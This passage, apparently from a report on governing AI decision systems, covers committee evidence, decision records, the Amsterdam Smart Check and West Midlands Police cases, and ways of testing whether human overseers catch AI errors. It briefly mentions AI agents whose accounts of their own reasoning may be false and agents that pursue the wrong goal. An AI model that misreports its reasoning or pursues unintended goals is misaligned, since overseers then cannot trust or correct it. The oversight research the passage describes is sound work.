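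An explanation of one case rarely supports any of these decisions. The sole trader's file, for example, included two late payments by another firm. The explanation and the credit record together show that the officer was right to override the system, but not how many applicants the same mix-up affected, whether it began with a software update, or how many officers missed it.

In the fraud detection audit that Pathak describes, the auditors began by asking the company to explain a single refused transaction. To govern the system, the company also needed to know what share of all its decisions it could explain to the required standard, whether that share was changing, and whether it included the riskiest decisions. The company could not explain 23% of decisions to that standard overall, and the figure rose to 62% in the category with the highest regulatory risk.

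### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Example at the lender | What members can ask | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| System documentation | The supplier's instructions for use | What is the system for, and where does it do badly? | Whether it behaves that way with our applicants |
| Case explanation | The three shares in the sole trader's risk score | Why did this applicant get this recommendation? | How many others had the same problem |
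| Aggregate results | Overrides and complaints by type of applicant | Where do problems cluster? | What caused them |
| Governance record | Approvals, changes, open faults and the people responsible | Did we do what we decided last time? | Whether that decision was right |

A supplier's accuracy figure, however recent, is system documentation because it describes tests on other people's data. The lender can't use it in place of its own results.

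Several standard documents supply parts of this evidence. One is the model card, a short description of an AI model, usually written by its developer, that covers its intended use, training data, test results and known limits. Committee members can use the card to ask whether the training data included sole traders and which uses the developer advises against. They should also ask which version the card describes, because the FSB warns that suppliers may change the model a product runs on without adequate notice. The card would then describe a version the lender no longer uses.

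ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO, 2025), the international standard on AI impact assessment, gives guidance on assessing how a system and its foreseeable uses may affect individuals, groups and society. A committee can use such an assessment to ask about harm to people who never see the software, and about uses nobody planned, such as officers using the risk score to set interest rates. An assessment made before launch is a forecast, so members should compare it with later complaints. ISO recommends repeating the assessment throughout the system's life.

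Logging standards help committee members ask what happened and what changed. The European draft on logging, prEN 18229-1 of May 2026, is the first part of a planned standard on trustworthy AI. Its contents list includes events that may point to a hazard, may indicate a substantial modification, or help the organisation using the system to monitor it. The draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The contents list mentions people who review results in only one place, under remote biometric identification, so the lender should not count on the supplier's log to record what its officers did.

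### What to record at the time

The lender therefore needs its own decision record for each case. For the sole trader, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| Version and time | Version 4.2, 14 May, 10:12 | Software |
| Inputs | Debt ratio 0.8, three late payments, three years trading | Software |
| Output | Risk 0.53, refuse | Software |
| Explanation on screen | Three shares, and the counterfactual about late payments | Software |
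| Documents opened | Credit record, 10:15 | Software |
| Decision | Approve | Officer |
| Reason | "Two late payments belong to another firm. Registration numbers differ." | Officer |
| Later events | Credit record corrected 16 May | Team leader |

The officer chooses a decision and types two short sentences. The software should save the explanation exactly as it appeared, because a later calculation may use a newer version of the system and give different shares.

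Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, argues that institutions need a record of the reasoning made as it occurs, and that a trail assembled afterwards from logs is not enough. Seck's proposed software writes an entry at each step and links the entries in a hash chain. Each entry contains a code calculated from the one before it, so if someone later alters an entry, the codes no longer match. The codes don't show whether an entry was true when it was written, and an AI agent's account of its own reasoning may be false. The design comes from a single independent researcher, and the paper's 11-case test compares AI systems with each other but doesn't test whether a committee can use the records.

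### Choosing cases for the committee

A random sample shows members what usually happens, but it easily misses rare faults. If the system attaches another firm's payments to 1% of applications, the chance that a random sample of 60 contains none of them is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. A sample of about 300 would be needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The lender should therefore add deliberately chosen cases, such as overrides, complaints and types of applicant on which the system performs poorly.

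Analysts must keep these groups apart when they calculate totals. Suppose a reviewer rereads 30 of the quarter's 315 overrides and 30 of its 2,685 acceptances, and disagrees with the officer in 13 of the overrides and one of the acceptances. Adding these up gives 14 out of 60, or 23%, which would alarm any committee. But overrides make up only about a tenth of all cases. Weighting each group by its real size gives a much lower figure:

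(315 × 13/30 + 2,685 × 1/30) / 3,000 ≈ 7.5%

The estimate is rough because the single disagreement among the acceptances stands for about 90 cases. If the reviewer had found two disagreements, the result would be 10.5%. The paper should give the sample size beside the percentage so members can see how much one file can change the result.

Whoever chooses the cases also has some power over the committee. The FSB suggests that banks assign monitoring after launch to staff who did not design or develop the system. The lender can do the same with sampling by having a risk analyst choose the cases instead of the project team.

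### Summarising overrides and complaints

The 315 overrides include both corrections and mistakes, so a useful summary groups them by reason and type of applicant, and adds a second reader's view of a sample from each group. The FSB recommends tracking overrides and using the patterns to improve both the system and its oversight. For AI agents, it also advises looking into reviewers who approve everything unchanged and overrides that suggest the agent is pursuing the wrong goal.

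Figures for individual officers are better left with the team leader than shown to the committee. An officer with many overrides may have had harder files, and if the committee saw a ranking, all eight officers would learn to aim for the average number of overrides.

Complaint counts need to be compared with the number of applications from each group. Suppose 14 applicants complain in a quarter, and five of them are sole traders. If the lender had 300 applications from sole traders and 2,700 from everyone else, the complaint rates are 1.7% and 0.3%, so sole traders complained at a higher rate even though they made fewer complaints. Committee members who rely on complaints will also hear about wrong refusals long before they hear about wrong approvals, because people complain when a lender refuses them but rarely when it approves a loan they will struggle to repay.

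### What the operator says in person

The committee has about 20 minutes for the system each quarter, and it could usefully spend five of them with a case officer. The officer can describe what the screen showed, why they opened the credit record, what they found and what they did. They should separate what they knew at the time from what they learned later.

Operators should also say only what they can vouch for, such as "The score counted three late payments", which the decision record supports. If they say "The system thought she was unreliable", they are guessing about the software, and committee members may let that guess influence their decision.

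Members can then ask questions that no form covers, such as whether the officer would have opened the record on a busier day, whether colleagues had seen the same mix-up, and what would have made the mistake easier to notice. "I don't know" has to be an acceptable answer. The committee should sometimes hear about a case the officer got wrong, which will only work if the officer isn't punished for describing it.

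### How the decision gets back

For a committee's decision to affect how operators work, someone has to turn it into a changed screen or a written instruction, with a start date, a reason and the name of a person who can answer questions.

The next meeting should begin by checking whether the change took place. The FSB includes who is accountable, what monitoring has found and which repairs are outstanding among the things to document for each AI use. If the supplier promised a fix in July and the October paper still lists it as open, members can ask why and consider a tighter restriction.

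### A one-page paper for the lender

The following invented paper asks for one decision. Test results would go on a separate sheet.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision requested | Restrict the system for sole traders from 1 August. If the file shows late payments, the software will hide the recommendation until an officer has confirmed the firm's registration number. |
| Use of the system | It recommends approval or refusal of loans to individuals, including sole traders. Officers make the final decision. |
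| Changes this quarter | The supplier changed the search for credit records on 3 April. We learned of this on 20 May. |
| Volume | 3,000 recommendations, 300 of them for sole traders. Officers overrode 315. |
| Findings | Officers reported nine files that contained another firm's late payments. All were from sole traders and came after 3 April. We then checked the other 60 sole traders we had refused since that date, found four more and reopened their cases. |
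| Complaints | 14, five of them from sole traders. Two sole traders did not recognise the late payments we had quoted. |
| One case | A woman who has run her own business for three years applied for a loan. The system recommended refusal, partly because it counted three late payments. The officer opened the credit record and saw that two of them belonged to a firm with a similar name. With one late payment, the system would have recommended approval. The officer approved the loan and reported the error. |
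| What we don't know | Whether this happened before 3 April. Whether the search also misses real late payments, which would make some applicants look safer than they are. |
| Options | Continue unchanged. Restrict as above, for less than two hours of extra work a month. Suspend the system for sole traders, for about 25 hours a month. |
| Responsibility | The head of credit operations will report back in October. |
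| Preparation | The team leader wrote this paper. A risk analyst outside the project chose the cases. All decision records are available. |

Members reading the paper might ask why it took nearly seven weeks to discover the supplier's change, and whether the contract requires the supplier to give notice. The four extra files show that officers had refused people because of someone else's debts, so members could ask what those officers had on their screens. They might also reject the proposed restriction, because if the search misses real late payments, the file will show none and the new check will not appear.

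### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Real committees have had to work with much messier evidence. Amsterdam developed an algorithm called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications its staff should investigate, using 15 pieces of information about each applicant. The city chose a type of model whose scores people can trace to the inputs, so it could explain individual cases better than most. Journalists later obtained several versions of the model and data on its results, and they describe the project in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

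City staff presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a research website, they explained the system's purpose, data and variables, its effect on staff's work, and a bias analysis. In March 2022 the Council advised the city to stop. It thought that using age was discriminatory and objected to the lack of democratic control. It also called the algorithm "disproportionate", since only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

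The Council could learn what the system would do and what it would use, which was enough to question whether the city should build it. The city tested how the model would treat recent applicants only in May 2022, two months after the Council gave its advice, so the Council couldn't consider the results. The test showed that the model wrongly flagged migrants more often. By then the city had dropped age and some other variables in response to the Council, but it continued the project. Members of the elected city council heard of the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to start. One member, Elisabeth IJmker, felt the city was informing the council rather than asking it.

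Before the pilot, the city adjusted the training data to remove the bias against migrants. When it used the model on live applications in 2023, bias appeared in the opposite direction, with Dutch nationals and women more likely to be wrongly flagged. The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project that November. Elected members had their best evidence only the following year, after the main decision. They examined the final evaluation, held an extra technical session at the request of two parties, and agreed in April.

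Accounts of the pilot's results differ. openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method and wrongly flag fewer people. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an independent analysis of the city's results, found mostly an increase in investigations, with hardly any improvement in finding applications that deserved one. It also notes that the model had fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city had no direct comparison. The journalists' analysis deserves more weight because it is more detailed and matches their published data.

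A member of the public who looked up the system would get an even more favourable impression. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use. But it still lists the advantages the city expected before the pilot, including that the model judges applications better than staff and treats groups more equally. A committee paper can become outdated in the same way if nobody replaces its forecasts with results.

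The choice of measure can also change which group a model appears to disadvantage. In one set of results, Amsterdam's first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants, which suggests bias against non-Dutch people. But of the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33.3% of the non-Dutch and 39.6% of the Dutch, which suggests the reverse. Both calculations are correct. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice was reasonable but political, and IJmker worried that the city's many protocols had obscured questions such as "what is bias?" A committee should be told who chose the measure and what the alternatives would have shown.

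European data protection law prevented the city from giving Lighthouse Reports individual files, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and returned totals. When the city repeated parts of its earlier analysis, it could not fully reproduce its own results. An organisation that wants to answer questions years later has to keep the exact data and code behind each figure.

### West Midlands Police

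A committee may also receive material from an AI system without knowing it. In October 2025, Birmingham City Council's Safety Advisory Group, which took advice from the police, decided that supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv could not attend a match at Aston Villa. The police's intelligence material referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

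When MPs on the Home Affairs Committee looked into the ban, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told them that the force did not use AI and that the error came from a Google search. He corrected this in January 2026, writing in a letter quoted by The Spectator Australia that the match "arose as a result of a use of Microsoft Copilot", an AI assistant. He said he had honestly believed the earlier account, which others had given him as he prepared for the hearing.

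The headline of Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* puts the error "behind" the ban, which overstates the error's role. The Chief Inspector of Constabulary reported to the Home Secretary in a letter of 14 January (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*). The Home Secretary then told MPs that the Chief Inspector had called the force's record keeping "poor" and its checking of intelligence a "significant concern" (Mahmood, 2026, *2026 Statement on the Chair of West Midlands Police*). Her statement, which Westminster Brief also carries, adds that the force looked only for evidence to support a ban and that its summary for the advisory group's meeting on 24 October was inaccurate. MPs similarly found that the force was "overly reliant on inaccurate and unverified information" (Local Government Lawyer, *Councillors should be barred from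 sitting on Safety Advisory Groups*), a problem that a ban on AI assistants would not have fixed.

The advisory group could question the police's conclusions, but it had little chance of spotting an invented football match unless someone looked it up. MPs got further because they could write to the chief constable and question him in person. Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban* records a member telling the House that the committee was surprised by what its "simple request" for an explanation exposed. Even so, the force's first answer about AI was wrong, because the person answering had not done the search and relied on what he had been told. A note beside the claim, giving the tool, the date and the source that confirmed it, would have let anyone in the force answer correctly or find that no source existed. The matter was still open in August 2026, when the police watchdog wrote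 to MPs about its investigation of officers, staff and the former chief constable (*Letter from the Independent Office for Police Conduct*, 2026).

### Hospital boards and bank committees

There is much less evidence about hospital boards. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (Joseph, 2025) advises hospitals to set up an AI steering committee of senior executives, and describes two pilots in which staff had model cards. One system predicted how long patients would stay, and by the sixth week 78% of case managers were using it. A board could tell from that figure that staff had adopted the system, but not whether they understood its limits. The monitoring proposed in the paper is more useful to a board. Software regularly compares results with a baseline, opens an incident when a measure crosses its limit, and can return to an earlier version if safety is at stake.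 Board members could ask what staff did about each incident. Neither this paper nor the head-scan example by Gaube and colleagues records a real board questioning its evidence.

The FSB describes banks' practices without naming institutions. Some large international banks keep a central inventory of AI uses, with the purpose, risk rating, dependencies, approvals and responsible staff for each. Some banks that use less AI keep a spreadsheet. Inventories may also list the tools an AI agent can use, and a few banks "certify" an agent for work within set limits. A model-risk committee can use such an inventory to find out where the bank uses AI and who approved it, but not whether the approval rested on good evidence. The FSB doesn't describe what any committee asked or refused.

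British banks also follow model-risk principles that the Bank of England issued in 2023. The Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* says these apply to any technology but deliberately include factors relevant to AI. In June 2026, members of the AI Consortium, a forum that the Bank runs with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), discussed the difficulties of applying the principles to generative AI. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) list limited transparency from suppliers and unpredictable outputs among them. Members also noted that most uses combine several models, each of which can change independently. A committee that approves one model may therefore know little about the whole system.

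### Whether documents and accountability improve judgement

The case for model cards, impact assessments and committee papers still rests mostly on argument. The FSB and ISO offer guidance but no experiments. Joseph's pilots introduced model cards together with training, monitoring and management support, so we can't tell from the results what the cards contributed. None of the three sources shows that better documents help reviewers make better decisions about a system.

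A fairly simple, direct test would use a past system with a known fault. An organisation could give some reviewers only the supplier's documents and others the same documents plus a one-page paper and six decision records, then compare how many in each group found the fault and chose a suitable restriction. Asking reviewers which set they preferred would not be enough because preferences, like operators' ratings of explanations, may not show whether the material improves decisions.

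Officers may also check more carefully when they expect to justify a decision. The evidence from Amsterdam and Birmingham can't confirm this, because neither offers a comparison with similar officials who expected no questions. The effect may well depend on what officers have to justify. Those who might have to explain any decision have a reason to open the credit record each time, whereas those who have to explain only overrides have a reason to accept the recommendation. Officers might also put their effort into writing a more defensible reason for the same hasty decision.

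The lender could test this by choosing one application in ten at random and telling the officer, before they start, that the team leader will ask about the decision. Each officer would get about twelve of these a month. The software already logs which documents officers open, so the lender could compare the two sets of cases without any extra forms. If officers open more records but their decisions don't improve, the advance notice is mostly just making the files longer.

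### Doubts about the human in the loop

Some financial regulators now doubt that having a person approve each output, known as a "human in the loop", is a good safeguard. Alexander reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (May 2026) that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB had suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

The industry has similar doubts. In February, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported industry participants' view that AI was straining established ways of validating and controlling models. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), one member at that month's meeting expected errors to become harder to detect as firms use more AI, and thought firms might have to monitor the parts of a system in real time. By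 June, members were observing that firms rely widely on human approval even though it may not be practical everywhere, and suggested rehearsing bad outcomes in advance. The members come mostly from banks, technology firms and universities, and the minutes state that their views are not those of the Bank or the FCA.

The FSB's draft takes a middle position. It keeps human approval of every decision as an option where accuracy matters more than speed, such as for a health insurance claim. It considers real-time human monitoring of AI agents impractical as their number grows, and suggests limiting what they may do, requiring approval for high-risk actions, and using other AI systems to monitor them. In every case, it says institutions and individuals "retain ultimate accountability".

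The doubts are well founded where people approve hundreds of outputs they have no time or means to check. But the person with overall accountability still needs colleagues who understand the outputs and can answer questions about them. The FSB itself wants staff who can assess outputs and have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Guildford was accountable for his force's evidence and answered for it in person, but he passed on a wrong account because he didn't know how a colleague had found the match. An executive at the lender would be in the same position if no officer ever opened a credit record. The lender might reasonably stop requiring an officer's approval for its simplest applications, but it would still need officers who regularly check a sample of them, starting from the documents, and can tell the committee what they found.

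## Testing whether oversight works

A case officer can tell the lender's committee how one error was found. The committee also needs to know what share of the system's errors officers catch, which the lender's ordinary records don't show. Staff surveys, override totals and compliance checklists can all look good even when officers miss most of the errors.

### What surveys, override totals and checklists leave out

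In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat overreliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling. An officer who distrusts the system may still accept its recommendations because four more files are waiting. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and warn that people may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them.

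Satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether oversight works. In experiments described earlier, people preferred designs that did not help them catch more errors. Committee members can also be reassured too easily. According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a plain-language psychology article, people feel more comfortable with an AI system when a human is involved, even if that person improves nothing.

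As the example month showed, an override total doesn't separate corrections from mistakes. Suppose officers override 85 of 1,000 recommendations, 100 of which are wrong. If they chose the 85 at random, they would correct eight or nine errors and overturn about 76 good recommendations. Officers who chose carefully could also override 85.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, discuss checklists with items such as whether a stop button exists and whether someone has told overseers about overtrust. These items are easy to check, but an organisation can satisfy all of them without knowing whether its overseers detect errors. Testing overseers on real tasks can show whether they do, but it takes money, time and expertise in running such studies. The paper suggests combining the two approaches, such as by running an empirical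 test where a checklist leaves the answer unclear.

### Measuring what officers catch

Two rates describe officers' performance:

- H, the hit rate, is the share of wrong outputs that they override.
- F, the false-alarm rate, is the share of right outputs that they override.

To calculate them, the lender needs to know which outputs were wrong. It can plant the errors itself or have a reviewer with all the facts decide each case, preferably without seeing what the system recommended or what the officer did.

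The two rates often rise together, because an officer who becomes more suspicious overrides more of everything. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) therefore propose using signal detection theory, which separates how well people can detect errors from how readily they report them. In this model, the officer has some doubt about every file and overrides the output once that doubt passes a threshold. Wrong outputs cause more doubt on average, but some correct outputs cause more doubt than some wrong ones.

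Sensitivity (d′) is the distance, in standard deviations, between officers' average doubt about wrong outputs and their average doubt about right ones. The decision criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A high c means officers are reluctant to override.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 16% becomes about −1 and 5% becomes −1.64. An officer who can't tell wrong outputs from right ones has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their d′ is zero.

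Designers can use the distinction to decide what to change. Putting the payslip beside the income figure should increase d′, because errors become easier to see. Removing a five-minute form for overrides should lower c, because officers will act on weaker doubts.

When there are few errors to catch, an officer may catch all or none of them, which makes z infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors. An officer who catches four out of four errors then has a hit rate of 4.5 / 5, or 90%.

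Some outputs are hard to mark as right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues note that text from a language model can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. The lender could score each claim in an AI agent's income report separately, so that an officer gets credit for noticing the tax refund even if they miss the absent statement. The lender must also choose a standard of fairness before it can measure whether officers detect unfair outputs, as Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out.

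### Two designs for the lender

Suppose the lender tests two new screens on applications that are harder than usual, so officers catch fewer errors than in the example month. Each test includes 100 wrong and 900 right recommendations.

| | Design A | Design B | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden (of 100) | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Right outputs overridden (of 900) | 45 | 18 | 0 |
| Wrong final decisions (of 1,000) | 105 | 88 | 100 |
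| Sensitivity d′ | 1.39 | 1.53 | |
| Criterion c | 0.95 | 1.29 | |

For design A, H is 40% and F is 5%, so d′ is −0.25 + 1.64 = 1.39. For design B, H is 30% and F is 2%, so d′ is −0.52 + 2.05 = 1.53.

Officers using B catch ten fewer of the system's errors than officers using A, but they make fewer wrong decisions overall because they override fewer correct recommendations. Officers using A correct 40 errors and introduce 45, so the lender would make five fewer mistakes if it accepted every recommendation.

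The better design depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed AI error does k times as much harm as a needless override, the total harm is 60k + 45 under A and 70k + 18 under B. These are equal at k = 2.7. Above that, A is better, even though its officers make more mistakes in total. B is better than the AI alone unless k is below 0.6.

The committee should set k before it sees the results, and should consider whom each kind of error harms. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that a bad loan mainly hurts the lender's finances, while a wrong refusal mainly hurts the applicant. A value of k based only on the lender's losses would leave out the harm to the applicant.

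Signal detection theory also gives the best threshold for overriding. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* sets it at the ratio of right to wrong outputs, multiplied by the stakes in leaving a right output alone and divided by the stakes in correcting a wrong one. At equal stakes, the lender's threshold is 900 / 100 = 9, so an officer should override only if the signs in the file are at least nine times as likely with a wrong recommendation as with a right one. If the stakes in correcting a wrong recommendation are 2.7 times those in leaving a right one alone, the threshold falls to about 3.3.

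Another option is to keep screen B, which has the higher d′, and make overrides quicker. If this made B's officers as ready to override as A's, with F at 5%, the model predicts that they would catch about 45 of the 100 errors, more than with A. However, the difference of 0.14 in d′ has a standard error of about 0.22, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Comparing officers with the AI and with themselves

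The AI's performance without a human is an important benchmark, even if the lender would never let it decide alone. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a human does not in itself ensure better outcomes. This comparison takes little work because the software already stores every recommendation, and the lender only has to score them against the same reference answers.

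The lender also needs to know how officers do without the system. It can give some officers the same files with no recommendation, or ask officers to record their own view first. Suppose officers using design A do the latter, and disagree with the system on 150 of the 1,000 applications:

| Officer's first view | AI recommendation | Applications | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 805 | 805 |
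| Right | Wrong | 55 | 40 |
| Wrong | Right | 95 | 50 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 45 | 0 |

The officers make 140 mistakes in their first judgements. The recommendations help them reduce this to 105, but they would need to make fewer than 100 to achieve what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, where people and AI together do better than either alone.

Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that use these first views. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep a correct first view when the advice is wrong, here in 40 of 55 cases (73%). Relative AI reliance is how often they switch to correct advice when their first view is wrong, here in 50 of 95 cases (53%).

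These figures also help explain the 60 system errors that officers missed. In 15 cases, an officer had the right answer and gave it up. In the other 45, the officer had already made the same mistake as the system. A prompt to resist bad advice could help in the first group, but officers in the second need better information or training. In a separate 45 cases, officers kept a wrong first answer when the system was right. If they had given way in six of those cases, they would have made fewer mistakes than the AI alone.

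A model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) supports the earlier point that accepting more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person. The lender should therefore run the comparison separately for groups such as applicants with seasonal income.

Officers' first views are an imperfect substitute for a comparison group without AI, because an officer who knows that a recommendation is coming may put less effort into the first answer.

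### How many errors a test needs

A catch rate of 40% looks clearly better than 30%, but a test with 100 errors per design can't reliably tell them apart. The usual formula gives the number of wrong outputs needed for each design:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

The 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a difference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. A common variant of the formula gives 356, so the lender needs roughly 355 wrong recommendations per design. At 100 wrong recommendations a month, split between the designs, collecting them takes about seven months.

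Even this is too optimistic, because cases handled by the same officer aren't independent. One officer may check every payslip and another hardly any. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of cases per officer and ρ measures how similar one officer's results are. Suppose four officers use each design, with about 89 errors each, and ρ is 0.05. The divisor is 5.4, so 355 errors provide only as much information as about 66 independent ones.

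Adding more cases hardly helps, because with four officers per design and a ρ of 0.05, even an unlimited number of cases per design would be worth no more than 80 independent ones. The lender needs more officers, which it could perhaps get by pooling results with other customers of the same supplier. It could also have each officer use both designs in random order and compare each officer's results on the two, though habits from the first design may carry over to the second.

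A small test can still roughly measure one design. If eight officers each face 12 errors and catch 40% overall, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, or 12 after allowing for the same ρ. A small test can also expose a serious weakness. If all eight officers miss the same planted error, the true catch rate for that error is probably below about 31%.

### Planting errors

The most direct way to obtain known errors is to introduce them deliberately. AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system produces some wrong outputs to test whether people rely on it too much. In its example of an insulin pump, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. In an example about social benefits, the official must spot an amount that doesn't fit the family's income and needs.

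Under AESIA's guide, the provider supplies this mode. The deployer uses it before release and for training, then analyses how people responded. The draft European standard on oversight also has a clause on testing for automation bias.

The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones. The lender could take errors from past files, such as a bonus counted as salary or another firm's late payments attributed to the applicant, and change details that officers might remember. It should include both wrong refusals and wrong approvals, because people may treat them differently.

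Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a piece of student work that was wrongly marked 5 out of 10 when it deserved either 8 or 2. The researchers attributed the wrong mark at random to a colleague or an AI. Teachers also saw a list showing which answers were correct, and then gave their own mark.

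When a mark of 5 was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair mark if they believed the 5 came from an AI rather than a colleague. The researchers estimate that this distance was 0.3 points, or 22%, larger with the AI, although the raw averages differed by only about 0.2 points. When 5 was too generous, its supposed source made no significant difference. Each teacher marked only one exercise, so the study can't show how they would behave over a term. By contrast, two experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found no significant difference between the effects of the AI's false positives and false negatives.

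A test with a higher proportion of errors takes less time but is less realistic. If one test file in ten is wrong, as in normal work, an officer has to read 120 files to see 12 errors, which takes 20 hours at ten minutes each. If three in ten are wrong, 40 files are enough and the test takes under seven hours. But officers who keep finding errors will become more suspicious than usual, so the test will probably overstate how many they catch at work. The lender can use the higher error rate to compare designs and a smaller test at the normal rate to check how many errors officers actually catch.

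Announcing a test has a similar effect. In the experiments on warnings, telling people about possible AI errors made them less likely to adopt the AI's bias. The lender should still tell officers about the tests, because secret tests would damage their trust in managers. It can announce the period and purpose without saying which files contain errors.

### Safeguards for planted errors

Planted errors must never affect a real applicant. AESIA says the forced error mode should work only in test environments, because using it in live operation could cause a real error. The test environment can use the same screens and similar cases, but it should not be able to send a letter, release money or change a customer's record.

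AESIA's rule would exclude putting a fictitious application in the live queue, even though it could not directly harm any applicant. The test file might also get into the lending statistics or the data for retraining the system, and it would take time from real applicants.

Officers need protection as well. The lender should discuss the tests with staff beforehand, count them as working time, and show each officer the errors soon afterwards. It should use the results to improve screens and training, not to rank or punish people. If officers fear for their jobs, they will learn to override anything unusual during tests, which raises both H and F. A manager who sees only the number of errors caught would mistake this for better oversight.

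The lender should also remove personal details from past files and limit who can see the answer key. Someone independent of the project should confirm that each planted error is actually an error. Otherwise officers may lose marks for correctly defending a debatable recommendation.

### Drills for a failing system

A reliance drill tests how the organisation responds when the whole system becomes unreliable, while a planted error tests whether an officer spots a single bad output. The drill works like a fire drill, but takes place in a copy of the system.

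For the lender, the organisers could make the test version attach the wrong credit records to every fifth sole trader, starting on the second morning. They would record when the first officer noticed, whether others did, how long the report took to reach the team leader, and whether someone with authority restricted the system. Officers would then have to process a batch of applications without recommendations.

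This can uncover failures that a catch rate can't. All eight officers might correct the errors in their own files without anyone realising that the errors share a cause. The team leader might understand the problem but not know who is allowed to stop the system. Officers might also find manual work slower than the 25 minutes per application that the lender assumed.

Drills happen too rarely to measure performance precisely, and people may prepare for them. Drills are more useful for finding things to fix, such as a missing phone number or a stop procedure that only one person knows.

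### When only approved loans show an outcome

So far, the lender has relied on planted errors or a reviewer's verdict. Repayment would be better evidence of whether real decisions were right, but the lender sees it only for the loans it makes. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour, now at Google DeepMind, encountered it as a graduate student while advising a company on very small loans. The data showed what happened when officers approved an applicant whom the AI would have refused, but not what would have happened if they had approved an applicant whom they refused and the AI would have accepted.

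Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, offer a partial solution. The organisation decides at random, for each case, whether the person sees the AI's recommendation. The person still makes every decision. At the lender, the results might be:

| Per 1,000 applications | Officers alone | Officers with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and defaulted | 70 | 66 | −4 |
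| Approved and repaid | 630 | 654 | +24 |
| Refused, outcome unknown | 300 | 280 | −20 |

The lender doesn't know how many refused applicants would have repaid, so it can't count all the wrong decisions in either group. But it can estimate the difference between the groups, because it assigned cases at random and both groups should contain the same share of applicants who would repay. If officers with AI approved 24 more of these applicants per 1,000, they must have refused 24 fewer. They also approved four fewer applicants who defaulted, so they made 28 fewer wrong decisions per 1,000.

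Random assignment makes the groups equal only on average. With 1,000 applications in each group, the estimate of 28 has a standard error of about 28, so the lender would need many more applications before relying on it.

The method is less exact when measuring how the AI would perform alone. Suppose officers refused 60 applicants whom the AI would have approved. If approved, all 60 might have repaid or all 60 might have defaulted, so the AI could have made anywhere from 60 fewer mistakes than the officers on these applicants to 60 more. Ben-Michael and colleagues show how to narrow this range by combining data from both groups, but not how to remove it without further assumptions.

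They applied the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to release arrested people or require cash bail. In a random selection of cases, the judge saw a recommendation from a risk assessment tool, which used age and nine factors about criminal history.

The judge agreed with the tool in about 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation and 75.5% when seeing it, but the share of wrong decisions did not change. The researchers estimated that the tool alone would have made significantly more mistakes in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. It would have imposed cash bail on too many people who would have caused no problem. A court that measured only agreement would have seen that the tool influenced the judge, but would have missed that the decisions did not improve.

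The method assumes that showing an officer the AI's output affects the applicant only through the officer's decision. This assumption fails if officers who see the output also set different interest rates, since the rate can affect repayment. The method also assumes that one case doesn't influence the next, which is doubtful for officers who use the same system every day.

### Why a one-day test can mislead

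People change as they get used to a system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with this. They define four effects, which an invented example for the lender's third month can illustrate:

| Officers in month three | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Have never had recommendations | 86% |
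| See recommendations for the first time | 90% |
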